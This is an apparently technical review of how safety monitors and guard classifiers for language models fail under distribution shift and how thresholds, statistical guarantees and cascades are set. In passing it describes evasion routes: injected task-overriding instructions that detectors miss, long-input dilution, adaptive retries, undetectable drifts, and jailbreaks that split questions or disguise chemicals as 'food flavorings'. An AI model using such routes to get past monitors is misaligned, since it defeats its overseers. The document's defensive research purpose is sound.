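Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts in a collection of short, direct prompts, then kept that threshold for other kinds of input. The detectors were one from the company ProtectAI, the two versions of Prompt-Guard-2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that he prompted to act as a judge. Each cell of the table gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs flagged.

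| | Direct prompts | Jailbreaks | Scams and misinformation in documents | Task-overriding instructions in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | 53% / 1.0% | 1% / 16.6% | 22% / 14.5% | 69% / 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M | 84% / 1.0% | 8% / 19.6% | 90% / 2.7% | 97% / 2.7% |
| ProtectAI | 55% / 1.0% | 14% / 1.3% | 65% / 39.7% | 69% / 39.7% |
| Language-model judge | 31% / 1.0% | 8% / 8.8% | 47% / 0.1% | 80.5% / 0.1% |

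A task-overriding instruction makes the model do something other than what the user asked, such as answering in another language. Its wording needn't be harmful.

The three dedicated detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, but distribution shift explains only part of this. They already missed 53% to 84% of attacks in the direct prompts, which Biswas had used to set the thresholds. They missed a much smaller share of jailbreaks, partly because two of them also flagged far more harmless prompts. In a further test on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, ProtectAI's detector flagged 46%, the Prompt-Guard-2 models 19% and 13%, and the judge 3%.

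In the last column, the judge and ProtectAI's detector both missed most of the attacks, but for different reasons. The judge still ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but its threshold was too high for documents. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, a tenth of the rate Biswas had allowed. ProtectAI's detector ranked the cases worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42, and flagged 40% of the harmless documents but only 31% of the attacks.

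Biswas then reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless documents. ProtectAI's detector missed 99.3% of the task-overriding instructions, about the same as if it had flagged a random 1%. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed 96%, and the smaller one missed all of them. These detectors had lost most of their ability to separate attacks from harmless documents, so no choice of threshold could make them effective.

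Biswas calls the judge's problem a pure calibration failure that a better threshold would fix. He is probably partly right, but he doesn't report the judge's recall after resetting its threshold. Even with an AUROC of 0.909, the judge might catch no additional attacks until its threshold is low enough to flag 11% of the harmless documents. Lowering the threshold would then not help an operator who can tolerate flagging only 1% of them.

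Most of the documents were also very short, with a median of 19 tokens, so real emails and web pages could give different rates.

### Rankings often carry over better than thresholds

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) gives a clearer example of misplaced thresholds. It fitted a probe and a threshold in each of 20 subject domains, then tested each pair in the other 19. Average AUROC fell only from 0.952 in the original domain to 0.943 in the others. But thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate produced a median rate of 7%, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. The probe's calibration error also rose from 0.023 to 0.156. Average accuracy fell by only about two points, so anyone checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

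*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on new harmless inputs. It warns that the tidy instruction datasets developers use to set thresholds can differ a lot from what real users type.

A change in inputs can also make a monitor rank examples less accurately. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests in 18 datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the usual test, where training and test examples come from the same datasets. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time from training and tested the probe on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across the four language models he tried, AUROC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

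The usual test is too easy because a probe can learn to recognise the dataset. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so knowing which of these a prompt came from was enough to classify it. Another classifier identified the source dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy.

With the threshold left at 50%, the Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in one unseen dataset and 43% in another. It flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in a collection of everyday instructions but 17% of ordinary Enron emails. An operator who watched only the average would not have expected these extremes. A probe on another model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the attacks in the dataset where the Llama probe caught 99%.

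Fomin's figures combine the effects of misplaced thresholds and lost separation. The AUROC of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of many probes, each trained with a different dataset held out. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its held-out dataset perfectly. Within individual datasets that contained both classes, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probes lost much of their separation on some datasets and almost none on others.

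The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73, but the scores moved less than this range suggests. Fomin chose thresholds to maximize F1, which depends on the base rate. In one of the datasets with a best threshold of 0.01, 95% of the examples were attacks, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98.

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied a related score, the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct. The score is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' inputs. A second model learns, from labelled public data, when the guard tends to be wrong, and then scores its verdicts on private traffic. Faulkner et al. tested five such models with each of three guard models on 13 datasets, holding out one dataset at a time.

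| Scoring model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 0.21–0.23 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.22–0.24 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.26–0.30 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Small network on text embeddings | 0.25–0.28 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Small network on anonymised embeddings | 0.26–0.35 | 0.57–0.66 |

(The ranges cover the three guard models. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.)

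Even at the best calibration error, confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average. The rankings were still useful. With Phi-4, the guard models were right about 29 points more often in the top fifth of verdicts than in the bottom fifth. Most of the AUROCs were modest, and one was only slightly better than chance, although Faulkner and colleagues describe them as high.

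The researchers suggest accepting the highest-scoring verdicts and sending the rest to a stronger evaluator. With the best scoring models, an operator could have accepted 24% to 36% of verdicts with at most 10% of them wrong. But the researchers found these cut-offs using the correct answers for the test data. An operator who can't inspect any private traffic wouldn't know where to put the cut-off, so the good ranking would be hard to use.

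### Why long inputs cause trouble

A change in input length can ruin a threshold in either direction. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

The researchers tested the probes on inputs they hadn't used for training or setting thresholds. No prompt appeared in more than one split.

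| Kind of input | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conversations about security, harmless or harmful | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmless or harmful | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreaks and automated red-teaming | No | No | Yes |

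The ordinary prompts used to set the threshold had nothing to do with coding, while those in the test were all coding prompts, which are easier to confuse with cyberattacks. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of three error rates: the false positive rate on ordinary prompts (weight 50), the miss rate (5), and the false positive rate on harmless security questions (2). These weights apply to rates, not single errors, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks, the weights would imply that one miss is about 100 times as bad as one false alarm on an ordinary prompt, even though the miss rate has a tenth of the weight.

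A probe of this kind calculates a value for each token and then combines the values into one score, a step called pooling. Suppose a request contains 20 suspicious tokens with a value of +10, and every other token has a value of −1. The average is +1.2 if the request has 100 tokens, but almost exactly −1 if it has 900,000, because the other tokens dilute the signal.

Attention probes use an average whose weights depend on the tokens. This helps, but not enough for very long inputs. If each suspicious token has 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 20 suspicious tokens carry 97% of the total weight in the short request and 0.3% in the long one.

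Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids dilution, because extra harmless tokens can't lower the maximum, but they can raise it and cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to trigger an alarm, and such errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens has a 0.01% chance of triggering an alarm, and a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

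Kramár and colleagues tried two designs based on maxima. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest value for each head. The other design calculates a weighted average over every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, but a suspicious phrase can still dominate a window's average.

| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmful conversations missed | Jailbreaks missed |
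|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% |
| Highest window average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

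All of these monitors flagged about 1% or less of ordinary short prompts, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the 82% rate. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax to fix attention probes that trigger too often on long inputs. But in their results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the long attacks, so its problem was dilution.

The windowed design came close to the attention probe trained on long prompts, without the cost of that training, which was 22 times as high. But it solved only the problem of length. It still missed about a quarter of the harmful conversations and 42% of the attacks from automated red-teaming. The researchers conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. (They also combine probes with a larger model that checks uncertain cases.)

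A separate threshold for long prompts might have helped the attention probe too, since it could have raised more false alarms and stayed within an acceptable rate. An operator always knows how long a prompt is, so this would be easy to do. The published error rates don't show how much the change would help, because they come from a single threshold.

### No alerts on 192 cases, then many

Xiao also tested a very cautious threshold on a monitor called DonkeyRail, a public classifier that scores how closely an AI agent's reply copies the records it retrieved. Close copying can mean the agent is passing on an injected instruction, but it can also mean the user asked for a quotation.

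For each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, Xiao collected 192 harmless replies and set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score. This allowed up to three alerts but produced none, so the top four scores must have been tied. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, the same thresholds flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

The wording of the requests and the format of the records had both changed, so the experiment can't show which caused the alerts. Chance may also partly explain Luna's result. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, and replies to the same template tend to get similar scores. If all the replies to a template trigger alerts together, seeing no alerts across 24 templates rules out only alert rates above about 12%. Sol's rate of 36% is too high to explain this way. In an earlier experiment, where calibration and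 test shared their templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms in the test.

The stricter threshold also made the monitor miss nearly all the dangerous replies. Of the 19 Luna replies that passed on an instruction later agents followed, the monitor caught 11 at its default threshold and one at the stricter one. It scores how closely a reply copies its source, which is weak evidence of whether the reply is dangerous. Its AUROC for telling these replies from harmless ones was only 0.64, so a third threshold would hardly have helped.

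### Attacks that change over time

The inputs can also drift while the product stays the same. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Moving the threshold would not have undone this. With the false positive rate held at 0.1% on the last month's data, the old detector still missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, while one retrained weekly missed 0.3%.

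The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as using the true labels when people had labelled the whole first month. With only a week of human labels, the retrained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than a detector that was never retrained.

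A detector can learn from its own labels only while it still recognises most attacks. On two types of automatically generated attack that weren't in the data, the retrained detector caught 9% of one and 12% of the other. The main results may also understate how severe drift is today. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, sampled to reflect each template's popularity on a website at the time, so many later attacks repeated earlier ones.

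### How to tell a misplaced threshold from lost separation

An operator can look for a change without labels by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With windows of 100 scores, the test detected 87% of the shifts in his experiments without a false alarm in matching unshifted data. Detection took about 40 inputs on average. On mixed traffic, false alarms became more than five times as common unless he recalibrated the test on similar traffic.

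Such an alarm gives the operator a reason to investigate, but it doesn't identify the problem. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, most windows of 100 contain no harmful exchange, so the test mainly detects changes in harmless traffic. How different the inputs look is also a poor guide to how badly a monitor will do. In Biswas's study, a classifier could distinguish the original attacks almost perfectly from each new kind, even from the jailbreaks that the detectors caught best.

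Finding out what went wrong takes labelled cases of the new kind:

1. Run the monitor on harmless cases of the new kind and count how many it flags at the old threshold.
2. Reset the threshold so that it flags only the share of these cases that the operator can tolerate.
3. On fresh cases of the same kind, measure the false positive rate and the recall at the new threshold.

If recall returns to its old level, the threshold was misplaced. If recall stays low, the monitor no longer separates safe from unsafe cases well where the operator needs it to.

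A rise in the flag rate at a fixed threshold may be due to chance, so it needs a statistical check. Gao, for example, set a threshold at the fifth-highest score of 100 harmless cases, which should flag about 5% of similar cases. It flagged 14 of 75 new cases, or 19%. If the new cases had been similar to the old ones, the chance of flagging at least that many would have been about 0.2%, so the new cases almost certainly differed.

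If misses and false alarms both become more common at the old threshold, that alone shows that the monitor has lost separation. Both rose for ProtectAI's detector on documents, with misses going from 55% to 69% and false alarms from 1% to 40%. Raising the threshold to remove the extra false alarms could only add more misses.

If one kind of error rose and the other fell, the operator still has to reset the threshold to find out whether the monitor also became worse at separating attacks from harmless inputs. On documents containing scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model missed fewer attacks than on direct prompts but raised more false alarms, as would happen if the threshold were too low. With the threshold reset for 1% false alarms, it missed 68% of the attacks, compared with 53% on direct prompts, so it had also lost some separation.

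| What changed | What the operator finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Recall and false positive rate are unchanged, but precision isn't | Correct the log-odds |
| Position of the scores | Recall recovers when the threshold is reset | Set a threshold for each kind of input |
| Separation | Recall stays low when the threshold is reset | Retrain, redesign the monitor or give it more information |
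| Definition of harm | The old labels are wrong | Relabel, then test again |

Resetting a threshold takes little work, but the operator needs enough harmless cases of each kind of input. Confirming a false positive rate below 1% takes about 300 such cases, so separate thresholds for emails, code and conversations require about 900. The system must also tell the kinds apart when it applies the thresholds, which is easy if they differ by length or file type and much harder if they differ by the user's purpose.

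Restoring lost separation takes more work, and general-purpose fixes may not succeed. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset. The best one raised accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points, and another lowered it by 1.75. The fixes that helped in the other studies were more specific, either a pooling method suited to long prompts or regular retraining on recent attacks. Until a developer finds such a fix, the operator should plan as if the monitor didn't cover that kind of input.

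## What does a statistical guarantee on the threshold promise?

Suppose an operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless exchanges in a labelled sample. Even if the traffic doesn't change, the threshold may flag 2% of later harmless exchanges, because the sample was unusual by chance. Risk control methods allow for this chance error and choose a threshold with a guarantee on its error rate. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, and it holds for any monitor, including a useless one. A useless monitor can meet a limit on missed harmful exchanges by flagging far too much, or a limit on false alarms by flagging nothing.

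### Choosing the threshold

The operator needs a limit on an error rate and a calibration set, which here means labelled exchanges set aside for choosing the threshold. Suppose the limit is a false positive rate of 1% and the set contains 1,000 harmless exchanges.

Conformal risk control keeps the error rate within the limit on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced it for any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For false alarms, the operator takes the lowest threshold at which

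$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $k$ is the number of harmless calibration exchanges flagged, $n$ is the number of harmless exchanges in the set and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. With 1,000 exchanges and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag nine. The added 1 stands for the next harmless exchange, whose score is still unknown. That exchange gets flagged only if it ranks among the top ten of all 1,001. If it is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of this is 10 in 1,001, just under 1%.

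The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new exchanges, so a particular threshold's false positive rate can exceed the limit. With 1,000 harmless exchanges, about 46% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true false positive rate is above 1%. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of each gut polyp that an image model failed to mark. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have been above 10%.

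An operator who wants more certainty can use an upper confidence bound to choose a threshold whose true rate is within the limit with a probability of, say, 90%. In the example, the threshold can then flag at most five of the 1,000 harmless exchanges. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of five or fewer flags would be about 7%, but the chance of six or fewer would be 13%, which is above the 10% allowed. The stronger guarantee therefore requires a higher threshold, so the monitor catches less harm.

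*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that also works when the error rate doesn't consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases. The method tests whether each candidate threshold's error rate is within the limit, starting with the most cautious candidate and stopping at the first that fails. A threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit can be accepted only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test by luck, and the operator sets the chance of that in advance, at 10% for example. If no candidate passes, the method returns no threshold.

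### Guarantees for text as it is written

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied these methods to monitors that check a text repeatedly while a language model is writing it. Their scores measure safety, so an alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. The procedure for limiting false alarms amounts to this:

1. Collect texts labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, from the same source as the future ones.
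2. Note the lowest score that each safe text reached at any step.
3. Choose the highest threshold that keeps the share of safe texts falling below it within the limit, using either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound.
4. In use, raise an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold.

The limit applies to whole texts, so it already allows for the false alarms that build up over repeated checks.

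| Text monitored | What counts as unsafe | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics dataset | Wrong final answer | A Qwen model that rates each step |
| Conversations with Anthropic's red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful answers | Successful attack | Llama Guard, after each turn |
| Single answers from FineHarm | Harmful content | A small Qwen model trained to detect harm token by token |

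The mathematical solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of them right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. The researchers compared the thresholds with two versions of a more complex monitor, the e-valuator. It learns how the scores of good and bad texts develop, and it accumulates evidence over the steps.

The thresholds kept false alarms within the limits on all the data, while one version of the e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. The thresholds also raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. The e-valuators tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later.

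The share of unsafe texts caught depended heavily on the score. The specially trained model caught nearly all the harmful answers in FineHarm, while Llama Guard never reached 80% on the red-teaming conversations. For Mistral's solutions, the researchers also tried a score that takes almost no computation, the lowest probability Mistral gave to any token in a step. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught about half of the wrong solutions and the Qwen model's scores caught more than 90%, although the guarantee was the same for both.

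The limits in these experiments start at 5%, which is loose for a monitor of ordinary traffic, where harm is rare.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried limiting missed errors, rather than false alarms, on the mathematics data. The miss rate stayed at the chosen level, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions. But that share can't directly raise the false alarm rate, which is the fraction of correct solutions that are flagged. It seems more likely that Claude's errors were harder to spot, or that there were too few of them for precise calibration.

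### Limiting the harm that gets through

An operator might instead want to limit the harm rate among the exchanges that the monitor passes. Messoudi and Mansar show how this rate depends on calibration. With $S$ for the score, $\tau$ for the threshold and $c(S)$ for the observed harm rate at that score,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid S<\tau) = \mathbb{E}[S \mid S<\tau] + \mathbb{E}[c(S)-S \mid S<\tau]$$

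The first term is the average score of the passed exchanges, which is always below the threshold. The second is their average calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated monitor. So if the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 2%, less than 2% of the passed exchanges are harmful.

Monitor A meets this limit without stopping anything, because all its scores are 1%. A system with no monitor would also meet any limit above the base rate.

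A limit below the base rate is more demanding. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many answers a language model must withhold to keep the error rate of the others within a limit. The same calculation works for blocked exchanges. With $\pi$ for the base rate and $\alpha$ for the limit, even a perfect monitor must block a share of at least

$$\frac{\pi-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

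For a base rate of 1% and a limit of 0.5%, this is 51 of the 10,000 exchanges. Monitor C has to block about 63, drawn at random from its upper band. B has to block all 10,000 because even its lower band has a harm rate of 0.56%. A also has to block all 10,000. Kotte proves that with an uninformative score, blocking everything is the only way to guarantee a limit below the base rate.

Messoudi and Mansar tested three ways of choosing a threshold on 47 combinations of model and dataset, with six limits from 5% to 50%. Some tasks concerned safety, and others involved discarding irrelevant documents. The table covers results where a method returned a threshold and at least one test case passed it.

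| How they chose the threshold | Cases | Limit exceeded in the test | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it equal to the limit, as if the scores were calibrated | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Took the best one that met the limit on the calibration set | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn-then-Test, with a 10% chance of error | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

Choosing the best threshold on the calibration set exceeded the limit most often, but usually only slightly, as expected from chance error. Trusting the scores led to much larger failures. On one set of prompts, the model Span-01 had an AUROC of only 0.565. With the threshold set equal to a 15% limit, it passed 95% of the harmless prompts, but 61% of everything it passed was harmful. Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold for this model.

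Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a 5% limit. Without a threshold, the operator would have to block every prompt or keep every document. But Learn-then-Test could also relax an overcautious threshold. For a model called Jev on another set of prompts, it raised the share of harmless prompts passed from 69% to 97%, and the harm rate among the passed prompts was 12.8%, below the 15% limit.

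### What guaranteed recall costs

Limiting the share of harmful exchanges missed prevents monitor A from passing everything. But A can still guarantee 90% recall by flagging a random 90% of traffic. The next table shows how much traffic each monitor has to flag if the operator flags exchanges at random within a band where necessary.

| Guaranteed recall | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.6% |
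| 80% | 80% | 64% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 51% |
| 95% | 95% | 91% | 75% |

To reach 90% recall, B must flag its whole upper band, which contains 50 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and 80% of its lower band to catch 40 of the other 50. That makes 8,200 exchanges in all. C catches 80 harmful exchanges with its first 100 flags but needs another 4,950 flags to catch ten more. The guarantee holds for all three monitors, but poor resolution increases the number of flags needed to meet it. For C, that number also depends heavily on the required recall, because C can't separate the last 20 harmful exchanges from the harmless ones around them.

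Some guard models output only "block" or "allow", so they have no score to set a threshold on. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the same kind of statistical test to choose between instructions for the guard model. In one experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to detect instructions hidden in other text. When they limited missed attacks to 20%, it passed 86% of the harmless inputs and missed 11% of the attacks. With a limit of 10%, it passed only 58% and missed 2%. The actual miss rate was far below the limit, so the guard model may have blocked more harmless inputs than necessary. Small calibration sets also lead to more harmless inputs being blocked, because the test must be more cautious when it has less data.

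Strict limits on the miss rate also require many labelled attacks. With $n$ labelled attacks, conformal risk control can't guarantee a miss rate below $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing 90% recall requires at least nine attacks and 99% requires at least 99.

A guaranteed average can hide failures in a small group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that change the details of an AI agent's actions, such as the account that receives a payment. In one test, the operator set a limit of 10% on the violation rate, averaged over all the details of an action. The measured rate was 2.9%, yet every attack on a recipient or a similar target got through. The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of detail. This worked for targets, but at most 22 calibration examples involved passwords and other credentials, too few to guarantee a 1% limit.

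### The assumption behind the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Some methods make the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from the same source. A random sample of last week's traffic fits these assumptions well if the traffic is stable. New tasks, attacks and rules break them, so a guarantee wouldn't have prevented the threshold failures under distribution shift. When Kotte chose thresholds for a language model's answers on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases.

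Attackers who learn from their failures also break it. Jawad and colleagues tested attackers who could try up to 100 versions of each attack. At most 7% of the attacks got through with the instructions chosen for a 10% limit, compared with about 80% with instructions from two ordinary optimisers. The 7% is surprisingly low. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, 87% of attackers would succeed within 100 tries, so the guard model must have blocked most attacks however the attacker varied them. Jawad and colleagues rightly present this result as a test of robustness rather than part of the guarantee.

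### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An operator could try to cope with change by letting the threshold move. A common rule raises it after every alarm and lowers it slightly after every exchange without one. With $q_t$ for the threshold, $e_t = 1$ for an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ for the target alarm rate and $\eta$ for the size of the adjustments,

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

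With a target of 10%, one alarm raises the threshold as much as nine quiet exchanges lower it. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, adds up the changes over $T$ exchanges to get

$$\text{alarm rate} = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}$$

As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the alarm rate approaches the target, whatever the scores are. Because this holds for any scores, the rule needs no labels, but the alarm rate also doesn't show whether the alarms are correct. With monitor A's constant scores, the rule would flag every tenth exchange regardless of its content.

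The rule also adjusts the threshold to slow changes in the scores. If all scores rise by $c$ per exchange, the threshold rises at the same pace, and the formula gives an alarm rate of $\alpha + c/\eta$. Atarmla simulated scores from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a target of 10% and $\eta = 0.05$. When the scores rose by 0.0005 per exchange, the alarm rate was 11%. At that pace, the scores would rise by eight standard deviations in 16,000 exchanges, and the long-run alarm rate would still be 11%. A sudden rise is easier to notice at first, but a jump of one standard deviation caused only 20 extra alarms in total, however long the scores stayed high.

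These simulations move every score, whereas a new attack might affect only a few exchanges. A fixed alarm rate is a problem in that case too. If it stays at 10% while harmful requests grow to 20% of traffic, even a monitor that ranks every exchange perfectly will miss half of the harmful requests.

Checking the alarm rate more carefully helps somewhat. Each alarm makes the next one less likely, so the rate varies less than it would if alarms were independent. Atarmla calculated the correct range of variation and simulated 40 runs in which a drift added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate. A check based on that range detected the drift in all 40 runs, while one that assumed independent alarms detected it in none.

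Some drifts caused by attacks cannot be detected from scores alone. Suppose an operator must tolerate harmless drifts up to a certain speed in either direction. If a harmless drift lowers the scores at that speed while an attack raises them twice as fast, the scores rise exactly as they would under a harmless upward drift. Atarmla proves that no rule with a guaranteed false alarm rate for all the tolerated drifts can detect such an attack more often than it raises false alarms.

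Labels can distinguish the two cases. The usual self-adjusting methods that control actual errors need feedback on the system's own decisions, which a monitor rarely gets. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead sends a random share of cases to a person or a stronger model for labelling and adjusts the threshold using only those labels. For a stream of a million cases, it uses labels for about 1%. The method guarantees that its answers are right at close to the chosen rate on average, even if the data change. However, an answer can be "safe or unsafe", which is useless but always counts as right. The guarantee also assumes that the stream of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who react to the monitor's decisions.

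Kotte found that feedback on only the answers a system gives wasn't enough to keep a self-adjusting threshold within the error limit. The threshold exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers between datasets, as the fixed threshold had. A method that received feedback on every answer, including the withheld ones, never exceeded it. But it had to withhold many answers, because the model was wrong on at least 40% of the new questions and the limit was 10%.

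### Is a guarantee still worth having?

Defenders of these methods accept most of these limitations. Jawad and colleagues write that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate their guarantee, and they recommend using it alongside other defences. They argue that an operator can choose how many attacks to risk missing and see how many harmless inputs the guard model blocks as a result. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen without a statistical test has no guarantee, but people may still treat its intended error rate as one.

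The defenders are right about stable traffic. In Messoudi and Mansar's tests, thresholds set without a guarantee exceeded their limits in about half the cases, while those set with Learn-then-Test did so in fewer than a tenth. But a guarantee could create its own false sense of safety if a company advertised 90% recall without saying how much traffic the monitor flags or which attacks the threshold was calibrated on. With those details, the guarantee is informative even about a weak monitor. An operator who learns that B has to flag 82% of traffic to catch 90% of the harm can see that B is unsuitable for refusing requests.

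## Can a second check make up for a weak first score?

Monitor B is too weak to justify refusing requests, but an operator can still use it to choose which exchanges a better monitor should examine. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap monitor scores every exchange and a more expensive one re-examines only some of them. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one that answers users could double the cost of the service.

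### What the second monitor adds

B's upper band contains 50 harmful and 950 harmless exchanges. If the operator sends them to a second monitor that flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 2% of the harmless ones, it flags 45 harmful exchanges and 19 harmless ones.

| | Exchanges the second monitor reads | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
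| B, then the second monitor | 1,000 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Second monitor alone | 10,000 | 90 | 198 | 31% |

B alone removes 2% of the Brier uncertainty, and the cascade removes 31%. Recalibrating B could not achieve this improvement, because all 1,000 exchanges in the band have the same score. The second monitor reads the exchanges themselves, so it can tell some of them apart.

A flag from the second monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90/2, or 45. Multiplying this by B's ratio of 5.2 gives about 234, which by Bayes' rule turns prior odds of 1 to 99 into a 70% chance of harm. The multiplication is valid only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently, and a second monitor that always agreed with the first would add no information. If B's 950 false alarms are requests that look suspicious to any monitor, the second one will flag more than 2% of them.

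The cascade can't recover the 50 harmful exchanges in B's lower band, because the second monitor never sees them. Its recall is

$$\text{recall of the first stage} \times \text{share of escalated harm that the second stage catches}$$

which is 50% × 90%, or 45%. Even a perfect second monitor would raise it only to 50%. Leaving aside computing costs, the second monitor alone is the better choice once a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

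An operator should therefore set the first threshold low. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some extra computing time, while a harmful exchange missed there is usually never caught. The operator should also send the second monitor a small random sample of the exchanges that the first stage passed. Otherwise a reviewer would see flags that are right 70% of the time and have no sign that more than half of the harm is getting through.

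### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built against jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past it by splitting a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of code, or by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". An answer about food flavorings looks harmless to a classifier that is given the answer without the question.

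The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This gave the monitor better evidence but increased its computing cost by half, so they looked for savings. The final system works as follows:

1. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes.
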